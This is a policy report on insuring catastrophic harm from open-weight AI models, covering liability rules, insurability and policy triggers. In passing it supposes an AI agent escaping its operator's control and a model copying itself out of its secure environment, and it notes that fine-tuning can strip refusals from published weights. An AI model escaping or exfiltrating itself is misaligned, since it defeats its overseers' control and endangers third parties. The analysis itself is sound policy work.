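# Catastrophe insurance for frontier AI: tying premiums to evaluation results for open-weight models

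## Insurance, catastrophic AI risk and open-weight models: the basics

Catastrophe insurance for frontier AI is a proposed form of regulation that would require companies building the most capable AI systems to insure against disasters those systems might cause. Premiums would fall when tests show a system to be safer. The hardest case is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and change the model.

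In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a large language model and wants to publish its weights, but the law first requires it to buy $1 billion of cover against harm to third parties. The insurer asks for test results showing whether the model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, whether it can break into a power company's network, and how long it keeps refusing harmful requests once an attacker starts retraining it. The insurer charges less if the results are good and more if they are bad, or it declines to provide cover, in which case the developer cannot legally publish the weights.

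Shipping already makes insurance a condition of access. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers that lack liability cover, and Iranian oil exports plummeted when the ships carrying them could not get it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS.

### How insurance works

Fire insurance is a simple place to start. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city's wooden houses stood close together and often burned, and Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit it with encouraging brick construction and better firefighting equipment. (Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that develops standards and audits for AI insurers, and Trout consults for it. They have a commercial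 interest in the comparison.)

Suppose a hundred houses each cost $300,000 to rebuild and each has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss per house, probability times cost, is $3,000. If every owner pays $3,000 into a pool, the pool can cover one fire, the average number per year. But in about one year in four there will be two or more fires, and the pool won't cover the claims. With 10,000 houses the average is a hundred fires, and there will be more than 120 in only about one year in fifty. A reserve of 20% on top of expected claims is therefore nearly always enough. This is risk pooling, and it works because one house burning does little to change the chance that another will.

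The premium, the price of cover for a stated period, has to exceed the expected loss because it also pays for the insurer's running costs and the capital charge, which is the return investors want on money held in reserve for a bad year. A policy also has a limit, the most it will pay, and losses above the limit fall on the owner or the victims.

Insurance can also make people less careful. For example, an owner whose house is insured against fire may stop sweeping the chimney. Economists call this moral hazard, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) ties its size mainly to the policy limit, since more cover gives the owner less reason to take care. Insurers try to limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the property, charging careless customers more, and refusing claims from those who broke the policy's terms. The case for insurance as a safety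 tool depends on these measures outweighing the carelessness that cover produces, which Trout accepts happens in some cases but not others.

Adverse selection arises before anyone signs a policy. If an insurer cannot tell brick houses from wooden ones and charges both the same, owners of brick houses will find the price too high and leave. Owners of wooden houses stay, claims rise, and so does the price. Something similar could happen with AI developers, who know far more about their models than an insurer does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were of similar capability and age, but the results differed dramatically, apparently because the companies had different safeguards. A questionnaire would probably have missed that difference,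 which is why there is interest in using test results.

Insurers also face accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. If all 10,000 houses are in one district, and each year there is a 1% chance that the whole district burns and otherwise no fires at all, the expected loss is still $3,000 a house, or $30 million in total. But the bill in any year is now either nothing or $3 billion, so a cushion of a fifth is useless. Selling more policies in the same district increases the possible loss. AI deployments are similarly concentrated. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of them rely on three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products.

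### Which conditions an AI catastrophe strains

Insurers have long-standing criteria for the risks they can take on. The first six rows below come from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which condenses a classic list of eight criteria that it traces to Berliner (1982). The seventh comes from Trout and colleagues' list.

| Condition | House fires | A catastrophe involving a frontier model |
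|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Mostly | Accidents do, but attackers choose when to strike |
| The insurer can assess probability and size | Long record of claims | No comparable record, and capabilities change within months |
| Losses are independent | Yes, short of a city-wide fire | One model or one flaw can cause claims everywhere |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Cost of rebuilding | Possibly trillions of dollars |
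| Both sides can accept the premium | Yes | Doubtful, given the capital charge for rare, enormous claims |
| The customer neither intends the loss nor grows careless | Inspections and arson clauses help | Depends on what the insurer can check |
| Time, place, amount and cause are definite | Usually | Nobody may be able to show which model the attacker used |

The failures of independence and bounded losses look like the most serious of these, because better data would not fix them. An insurer could know the exact probability of an AI-assisted epidemic and still be unable to pay the claims from one. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives two reasons, both matching the table, why the market cannot currently provide liability insurance for extreme AI catastrophes. Insurers have no stable history of damages to price from, and a single event could exceed the capital of any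 one insurer.

The lack of loss history may be the more tractable of the two problems. Insurability is a matter of degree and depends partly on an insurer's appetite for risk. Trout and colleagues judge that insurers of commercial nuclear power were pricing remarkably accurately by the 1970s, with very little loss data. This precedent is only partly encouraging for open-weight models. Nuclear insurers could send engineers to a known number of reactors at known sites, where the operators expected them. Once a model's weights are published, an insurer can't know everywhere the model is running or who is running it.

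### How large a loss, and from what

Insurers call a loss catastrophic once it reaches roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to cover single events in the low tens of billions, though with difficulty. They call losses above roughly $50 billion societal-scale risks, which private insurers could hardly cover. For comparison, they use three events that caused large losses in the United States. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update crashed computers around the world, cost the country tens of billions of dollars. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost it about $150 billion in today's money, and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion.

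Writers on AI policy often use "catastrophic" for the upper band, which conflicts with insurers' usage. The claim that insurers can cover catastrophic AI risk may be true in the insurers' sense but badly wrong in the policy sense. The $1 billion policy in the opening example is catastrophe cover by an insurer's standards, yet it would pay less than 1% of a loss the size of September 11. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil, a law professor, argues that if an AI system killed a million people, no plausible policy would cover the award, the company would go bankrupt, and most of the damage would go uncompensated. Even at $1 million a death, far below what courts can award, the total would be $1 trillion.

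Proponents of insurance worry about biological or chemical attacks carried out with a model's help, large cyberattacks, the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The evidence of risk is concrete for cyberattacks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and initially restricted access so that defenders could patch first. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model and shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Concern about biological attacks rests more on expert warnings about what models may soon enable. Loss of control is the most disputed risk, and insurance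 cannot cover its extreme form, human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive a payout.

Open release does not worsen all of these risks equally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave loss of control out of their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them private. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and also with accidents that spread through copies of a flawed model. Z.AI releases open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the distinction is useful to an insurer. Deliberate misuse by strangers is probably the largest risk that a policy for an open-weight release would have to price, and insurers have struggled with this kind of loss in cyber insurance.

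### Open, closed and in between

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but strictly that term also requires an open licence and more of the code and data behind the model. Most publicly released frontier models come without their training data or the full set of tools used to train them. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and customers reach it through a service where the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re puts Mythos in a further category, restricted distribution, in which only selected organisations get access.

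The stakes of open release have grown as the gap in capability between open and closed models has narrowed. In tests OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). One test on one subject cannot show that the two models are equally capable, and a high score does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Still, insurers can no longer assume that open models are too weak to pose a catastrophic risk.

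Three facts about open weights matter to an insurer.

A developer can open a closed model later, as Tse and colleagues observe, but cannot close an open one. Nobody can recall the copies that users have already downloaded. If a car insurer learns that a customer drinks heavily, it can cancel the policy and the customer has to stop driving, but cancelling a developer's policy after release would leave every downloaded copy running. Fixes also reach only the users who choose to install them. The insurer therefore has to decide whether to provide cover almost entirely before release, based on the test results available by then.

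The developer of an open-weight model cannot observe how people use the downloaded weights. It cannot count users, spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident back to a person. The insurer therefore loses its usual measure of exposure. Trout and colleagues suggest that premiums for AI products should follow the volume of use, somewhat as some car policies follow miles driven, but an insurer has no way to measure that volume for downloaded weights.

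Users can also alter the safeguards, the technical measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, can remove its refusals. It can also weaken them by accident, even when the new data is harmless. Once one person has shared a version without refusals, others can download it. The insurer is therefore covering every model that someone could make from the published one, and its tests have to account for these altered versions. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the danger among well-resourced attackers.

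Openness also helps the insurer, because outside researchers can examine published weights directly and check the developer's claims with the same tools an attacker would use. Restricted models are harder to check, and Global Reinsurance quotes Pocock's objection to them: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to good-faith testers, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. An insurance rule that priced every open release out of the market would also sacrifice wider benefits, including cheaper research, local control of sensitive data and less dependence on a few companies. Policymakers therefore often ask about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what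 existing models and tools already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that each release may add an acceptable amount of risk while the total rises substantially.

### A short history, and the state of practice

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that owners of AI systems be liable for certain harms without proof of fault and carry insurance to show that they could pay. In November 2023, Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) argued in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* that AI labs should pay premiums based on their behaviour to everyone they endanger, and do so before any disaster, because afterwards there might be nobody to pay. In January 2024, Weil proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller harms that signal a risk of uninsurable ones. Later that year, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout,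 2024) used nuclear power as the model for compulsory insurance, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) added a government scheme with risk-based fees for losses that no market could bear. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommended compulsory insurance for certain AI applications. In January 2026, AI Frontiers published a plan for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs, with payments tied to an index of each developer's safety. Later that year, Trout and colleagues proposed a plan that includes insurers, an industry-owned mutual, bonds and a government backstop.

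No publicly known policy prices catastrophe cover for an open-weight release by the model's test results. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements, and found explicit cover for risks such as false model outputs, declining model performance and the response to deepfakes. Other AI losses fall under older policies that don't mention AI, or under new exclusions. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030, mainly for businesses that build and use AI agents. They expect conventional private insurers to provide virtually no cover for societal-scale losses.

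## Deciding who is liable and who must buy cover

A liability policy covers what its holder owes to other people. If a developer would owe nothing to the victims of an attack, a competent insurer will charge very little for the policy, however dangerous the model is. The rules on liability therefore have to be settled before the tests, the price and the capital.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that companies that don't expect to pay for harm have no reason to buy cover and too little reason to reduce the risk. They were commenting on a draft that had presented insurance as a way to make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. Forcing companies to buy cover doesn't help if they escape liability anyway, whether through gaps in the law, a statutory immunity, a federal override of state law or weak enforcement. Suppose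 one release is twice as likely as another to enable an attack, but courts would dismiss every claim arising from either. Expected claims would then be zero for both, so there would be no reward for being safer.

A legislature could avoid lawsuits by ordering a payout whenever a defined disaster occurs. It would still have to decide whose policy pays and how much, which amounts to assigning liability by statute.

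### One attack, three kinds of claim

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A stranger downloads it, fine-tunes it until it stops refusing harmful requests, and uses it to shut down a regional power company for a week in winter. People die, and the losses come to $3 billion. The attacker is liable for all of it, but the police never find him, so the victims sue the developer. In the United States, they have three main options under tort law, which lets people sue for injuries.

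The first kind of liability is negligence. Victims must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their loss by that failure. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

A developer can be liable even when someone else uses its model to commit a crime. Courts generally recognise a duty of care wherever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and that can include making a crime easier to commit. They make exceptions for ordinary commerce, so a car dealer has no duty to check that a customer holds a driving licence. But in 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation keeping anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A model that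 can shut down a power grid seems closer to the anthrax than to the car, although its developer gave it away deliberately, perhaps for good reasons. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to hold that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he leaves open how far their liability should extend.

Someone else's alteration of a model does not necessarily protect its developer from a negligence claim. Developers know that fine-tuning can remove refusals, so a company that tested only the version it released would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The developer has a stronger defence if the person altering the model looked trustworthy. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's weights to build a diagnostic tool, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university may be liable, but not the developer, unless it had reason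 to expect carelessness. A court could also weigh the benefits of release. If a model helps defenders repair more systems than attackers break, publishing it may have been reasonable even though this attack followed.

Causation is probably the hardest thing to prove. A closed developer's logs may show who asked for what, but there are no such logs for downloaded weights, so the victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Even if they can, the developer will raise the question of marginal risk again, this time as a defence, by arguing that the attacker could have used another model just as good. The victims must also connect the harm to the developer's carelessness, for instance by showing that the tests it skipped would have led it to withhold the model.

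Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax these requirements where negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Victims of the drug DES often couldn't tell which company had made the pills that injured them, so courts let them recover from manufacturers according to market share. It is unclear what would replace market share for open-weight models, since copies are free and anyone can pass them on.

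A product liability claim focuses on the model rather than the developer's conduct. The victims must show that the model was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the harm. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product, though in 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated an AI chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Product liability also covers only sales and other commercial distribution, so it may not apply to weights released for free. In Ramakrishnan's reading, a company that gives weights away to promote the rest of its business has arguably distributed them commercially, while one with no commercial motive almost certainly has not.

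Alteration is also a bigger obstacle. The developer will say that the model refused harmful requests when it left the company, and that the attacker created the defect. The victims can reply that the design was defective from the start because the refusals were so easy to remove, but they then normally need to point to a safer design. If nobody knows how to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, they may have none to point to. That could weaken their claim, because courts rarely find a product defective without a safer alternative unless it has very little social value.

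Victims need not prove carelessness under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting is the traditional example. They must show that releasing the model is such an activity and that the release caused their loss. Courts have usually applied the rule to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell or distribute them. A leading restatement of American tort law also excludes any activity in common usage, so this is harder to show as more companies release models with similar abilities. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but victims would still have to show which model the attacker used.

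The licence is the developer's weakest defence. Open licences usually disclaim liability, but third parties who are harmed, such as a family left without heating, never agreed to those terms. Releasing a model for free does not make the developer immune either. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi traces the assumption that it does to the discredited doctrine of charitable immunity, and argues that liability should not depend on openness.

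### Developers who could never pay

A plaintiff may win the case and still not be paid in full. A defendant is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court could award, and damages beyond its means don't deter it. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes: a basic one costing $10 million, which leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe; an advanced one costing $50 million, which leaves a 0.5% chance; or a comprehensive one costing $200 million, which leaves a 0.1% chance.

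The table extends his example to compulsory insurance. It assumes strict liability, an insurer that can tell which programme the developer has adopted, and a premium equal to expected claims, with nothing added for running costs or the capital charge. The last three rows add the programme's cost, the developer's expected loss of its own $5 billion, and any premium.

| Millions of dollars | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
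|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Expected harm to everyone | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Developer's total cost, uninsured | 60 | 75 | 205 |
| With a compulsory $10 billion policy | 160 | 125 | 215 |
| With a compulsory $40 billion policy | 460 | 275 | 245 |

Spending an extra $190 million on the comprehensive programme instead of the basic one would reduce expected harm by $1.8 billion. The uninsured developer still does best with the basic programme, because it can't lose more than it owns. The advanced programme becomes cheapest with a $10 billion policy, and the comprehensive one only with the $40 billion policy. That limit probably exceeds the low tens of billions that private insurers could cover.

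Ramakrishnan instead uses the example to argue that negligence gives a nearly judgment-proof developer better incentives than strict liability, because taking more care might persuade a jury to let it off entirely. That prospect could justify the advanced programme, which costs $40 million more than the basic one and might spare the developer an expected loss of $50 million. The comprehensive programme would still not be worthwhile for the developer, because it costs $190 million more and can save it at most the same $50 million. His argument is also weaker once insurance is compulsory, because the developer then pays for the risk in advance, at least up to the policy limit.

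Trout gives further reasons for a mandate. The companies that move fastest may also underestimate the danger most, and a premium makes them pay for a risk they could otherwise dismiss as remote. A mandate also prevents adverse selection, although only among developers the law can reach. He expects insurers to monitor their customers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because they would pay the claims.

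Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability, which applies only after harm has happened. Their objection to the tax also counts against premiums tied to evaluation results, because an insurer needs much the same measurement to set a premium. Weil and Arnold also expect that AI harms can generally be traced to particular systems, which is reasonable for a service with logs but much less so for downloaded weights. Open models are therefore difficult for both insurance pricing and liability, because their risk is hard to measure before release and the responsible model may be hard to identify after harm occurs.

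### Competing liability rules

Weil would hold developers strictly liable and have courts add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, when a small accident reveals the risk of one too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose an AI agent escapes its operator's control and does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that one such escape in 10,000 would have cost $1 trillion. Since nobody could collect $1 trillion after the event, the court could charge for that risk in advance by adding $100 million (a ten-thousandth of $1 trillion) to the $10 million in compensation.

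The logic is sound, but applying it would require a judge or jury to produce the one-in-10,000 estimate from disputed expert evidence. Some states, including California and New York, also bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so in those states the extra damages would deter the developer directly but would not affect the premium. Near misses with open weights are also mostly invisible, because someone who tries and fails to build a weapon with a downloaded model leaves no victim who could sue and no log for the developer to find.

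Trout models his plan on the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be exclusive, meaning victims could claim against nobody else, and it would be capped and backed by compulsory insurance. Exclusivity reduces both litigation and accumulation risk. Trout defends the cap by arguing that a company can't in practice pay more than it owns, so a cap set well above that and backed by insurance gives victims more than they would otherwise get. He also argues that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful.

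The nuclear precedents involve much smaller sums than that. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers of cover under the Paris Convention, which applies to nuclear accidents in much of western Europe: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion is less than 1% of the level at which Trout thinks raising the cap further stops being useful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also warns of disputes over which events would count as an insured AI incident.

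Nuclear law also channels liability to the plant's operator rather than the reactor's designer. Trout channels it to the developer, which makes sense for a closed model because the developer both designs and operates it. Publishing the weights separates these roles. The original developer would then pay for a catastrophe caused by a company that had carelessly retrained the model, while that company, shielded from liability, would have less reason to take care. Trout's plan does not address open weights. A version that did would probably need an exception letting the developer's insurer recover its payout from whoever made the dangerous change.

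Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, mainly because strict liability would discourage useful technology. A developer collects only part of the benefit its model creates. If it must pay for all the harm, it may withhold abilities that do more good than harm, such as answering questions about medicine doses. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would work, since even a heavily subsidised developer would gain by disabling features that attract lawsuits, and legislators are unlikely to devise a subsidy for each feature.

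Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about dangers nobody knows how to prevent. Weil argues that developers can't be held liable for these under negligence law, because the victim can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent, and cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He seems right about the law, though a victim relying on this argument would have to persuade a jury that the developer should never have released the model.

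Strict liability is simpler to insure because the insurer only has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and the size of the claims. Under negligence, it must also guess whether a jury would find the developer at fault. Negligence does, however, let a developer use good test results as evidence of reasonable care. If the results were bad and the developer released the model anyway, they are evidence that it knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits therefore discourages companies from looking for risks, and he concludes that liability can't replace regulation that compels them to look. An insurer could partly offset this by charging more for an untested model or refusing to cover it.

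Liability can also push developers towards open release. Victims find it harder to prove that an attacker used a downloaded model, so a company worried only about lawsuits may prefer to publish the weights. Ramakrishnan thinks the effect is worse under strict liability, because under negligence a jury might decide that choosing the more dangerous form of release was careless. An insurance scheme that counted only claims victims could prove would create the same incentive, because open releases would look cheap to insure if nobody could trace the damage.

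### Whether free weights deserve an exemption

A company selling access to a closed model can pass its premium on to customers. It can charge risky customers more, require identification from anyone doing security research, and turn some people away. A publisher of free weights can do none of this, and it has no revenue from most of its users to cover a premium.

The publisher of a free model can't pass a premium on to its users, so charging one may end free releases, including harmless ones. Supporters of open models can use this to argue for exemption. It also supports the opposite conclusion, because a publisher that pays nothing can decide to release a model without facing the cost of misuse. A premium can influence that decision, which the publisher fully controls, even though it can't influence each user's behaviour.

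Another argument is that weights are a component, like steel or an electric motor, so whoever builds the finished product should be responsible. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should apply only to specific applications designed for particular customers, not to the underlying models. Courts have some sympathy for component makers. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective part liable for dangers in the product it went into, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown risks of every product that might use their parts. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is even stronger for general-purpose models, whose possible uses are far harder to foresee.

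The component argument works well when a hospital software company adapts a model badly, because there is a finished product and a solvent company behind it. It works poorly for the attack on the power company, because the attacker needed no finished product and the ability he used was already in the weights when the developer published them. An exemption could therefore leave publishers liable only for catastrophic harm that comes mainly from dangerous abilities the model had at release. A court would still have to decide how much later changes to the model contributed to the harm, which may be unclear for heavily retrained models.

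### Who could be made to buy

An insurance mandate works only if regulators can find the buyer and the buyer's decisions affect the risk. The four candidates for buyer are the parties that handle an open-weight model between training and use.

| Possible buyer | What it controls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training, testing and the decision to publish | Cannot monitor or charge users |
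| Fine-tuner | Its own changes, and whether to publish them | May be an anonymous hobbyist with no money |
| Hosting platform | Listings, removals and some download records | Did not make the models, and copies can move elsewhere |
| Deployer | The application, its users and its monitoring | An attacker running a private copy will not buy cover |

For catastrophic misuse, the original developer looks like the best choice. It knows most about the model, usually has more money than anyone who adapts the model, and is the only party that can prevent the first release. Trout reports research finding that developers tend to be the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that the operator's role shrinks as models become more autonomous or as the developer knows more than the operator. Some of that reasoning weakens after the model is released, because a fine-tuner may know things about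 the altered model that the developer doesn't.

Making every fine-tuner buy cover would be excessive. Ramakrishnan describes a hobbyist who downloads a flawed model and builds it into a small public application, and finds it implausible that this person should be held responsible for flaws in the original model. A narrower mandate could apply to companies that substantially increase a model's dangerous abilities, or that remove its safeguards and publish the result. It would reach businesses but few determined attackers, who can make the same changes privately.

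Hosting platforms are easier to find, and they could refuse to list uninsured models, much as the oil terminals described earlier turn away uninsured tankers. Checking for an insurance certificate would suit them better than buying catastrophe cover for thousands of other people's models. Deployers are the obvious buyers of cover for ordinary business losses, such as when an AI agent sends money to the wrong account. Their policies would not compensate victims of the power company attack, because the only deployer involved was the attacker.

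### The law in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas American courts have not settled whether software is one. Liability doesn't depend on fault. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

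The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group or a volunteer publishing a model for research would probably qualify. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services is a harder case, and the answer may depend on national courts. The directive describes free and open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, so weights under a licence that restricts use may not qualify. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, the manufacturer can be liable for the resulting defects, but the volunteer who wrote the software remains exempt.

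The directive would help some victims of the power company attack. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, but only individuals can claim, so the power company could not use it to recover its own losses. The developer would argue that its model was not defective when published. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and then makes it available to others as its manufacturer, so a person who retrained the model and published the new version would be responsible for that version. The directive does not require anyone to buy insurance.

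In the United States, the bills and statutes of 2025 and 2026 that Ramakrishnan cites deal mostly with who can sue and what developers must disclose. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. California's AB 316, now law, bars defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI system acted autonomously. California and New York also require developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Another federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would impose a duty to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", but that wording doesn't obviously protect people who aren't users, such as the power company's customers.

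As Ramakrishnan describes them, none of these measures requires a developer to carry insurance, but his list is illustrative, so some legislature may have a bill that does. Weil and Arnold are more concerned about proposals that would shield developers from lawsuits in return for transparency or outside testing. A state that adopted both such a shield and an insurance mandate would be requiring companies to insure against claims that its courts would dismiss.

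## Writing a policy for weights that cannot be recalled

Once a legislature has made developers liable and required them to buy insurance, drafters can take most of the policy's clauses from existing liability and cyber policies. But those clauses were written for customers who keep control of what they insure, and a developer gives up control of a model's weights when it publishes them.

### The covered event

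The drafter starts with the harms the policy will cover. Leung and colleagues point out that AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or part of the background. In the attack on the power company, the model was a tool that did what the attacker asked without malfunctioning. Some AI policies sold today cover "model errors" or "agent failures", so they might pay nothing for such an attack.

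Other losses involve a model but do not depend on what it can do. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of every public model repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, criminals had hidden a program for taking over Windows computers inside the model files. They could have hidden it in another kind of file, so a catastrophe policy priced on what the model can do should exclude such losses.

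Current definitions would also exclude much of what an open-weight policy has to cover. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The attack on the power company used an altered model for an undeclared purpose, so such a policy would exclude it on both grounds. The policy wording has to cover altered versions of the published weights and uses the developer never intended.

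Deliberate misuse needs its own clause. Insurers refuse to pay for harm their customer intends, but that rule doesn't rule out cover for a stranger's crime, which is an accident from the developer's point of view. The exclusions that cyber insurers have added over the years are a bigger problem. Trout and colleagues list critical infrastructure, attacks by states and "war-like acts" among them. A policy that copied these exclusions would not cover the power company attack, because of its target. The exclusion for states would also cause a dispute that nobody could settle, because the police never identified the attacker.

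*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes harm caused by users' misuse of a model from harm the developer causes by its own use, for example if a model running inside the company copies itself out of its secure environment and injures third parties. The paper uses this distinction to decide which lawsuits to bar, proposing to shield participating developers from tort claims over misuse. An insurer could instead use it to set separate limits and prices for the developer's own operations, which the insurer can inspect, and for strangers' use of the weights, which it can't. Anthropic named both kinds of harm as possible gaps in its insurance when it filed to go public, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

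The clause also needs a minimum loss. Trout reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, so a catastrophe policy can be limited to losses beyond what those policies cover. Suppose it pays for harm to third parties above $100 million, up to a limit of $1 billion. The power company attack, which caused $3 billion of losses, would use up the whole limit. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, accepts this kind of shortfall and aims compulsory cover at the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for.

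The insurance economist Martin Eling recommends narrow definitions and conservative limits for AI risks, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. A policy that covered only biological attacks, chemical attacks and the disruption of power, water and hospitals would be easier to price than one covering any catastrophe that involves AI. But it would leave victims without cover if the first catastrophe were of a kind not on the list.

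### What makes the policy pay

A court judgment is the most accurate trigger. The policy pays what the court says the developer owes, so there is little basis risk (the risk that the payout doesn't match the loss). But judgments are slow, and AI Frontiers warns that victims would go uncompensated and investors would face prolonged uncertainty while the case dragged on. If the case fails because nobody can prove which model the attacker used, the policy pays nothing despite the loss.

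Under a proven-loss trigger, the insurer's claims staff check what happened and pay without waiting for a court judgment. This can be much faster when the facts are clear. When they aren't, the insurer decides whether the evidence is good enough for a claim it would have to pay, and the dispute probably ends up in court anyway.

A parametric trigger depends on a measurement instead. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI system autonomously gaining access to resources above a set threshold. A developer might detect that on its own servers, but nobody can detect it on a stranger's private copy, so a trigger for open weights would have to measure the harm. Suppose the policy pays $1 billion whenever 500,000 homes lose power for 72 hours. The money could arrive within weeks, but an ice storm could trigger the payment with no AI involved, and an attack on hospital records would not trigger it.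 The drafter could exclude the storm by requiring a government agency to certify that AI played a substantial part, but that would bring back the dispute the trigger was supposed to avoid.

Leung and colleagues say catastrophe bonds for failures of widely used models haven't appeared because no parametric trigger for AI has won acceptance. They consider triggers such as a provider's outage or the withdrawal of a faulty model version, but these may not track insured losses closely. These measurements don't exist for downloaded weights, because there is no central service to fail.

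AI Frontiers also suggests an index trigger, which pays when industry-wide losses attributed to AI exceed a set level. Nobody has to show whose model was responsible, which is a large advantage for open weights. But a careful developer's cover would pay out because of a careless developer's release, which weakens the reward for care. According to AI Frontiers, linking premiums to each developer's safety could partly restore that reward.

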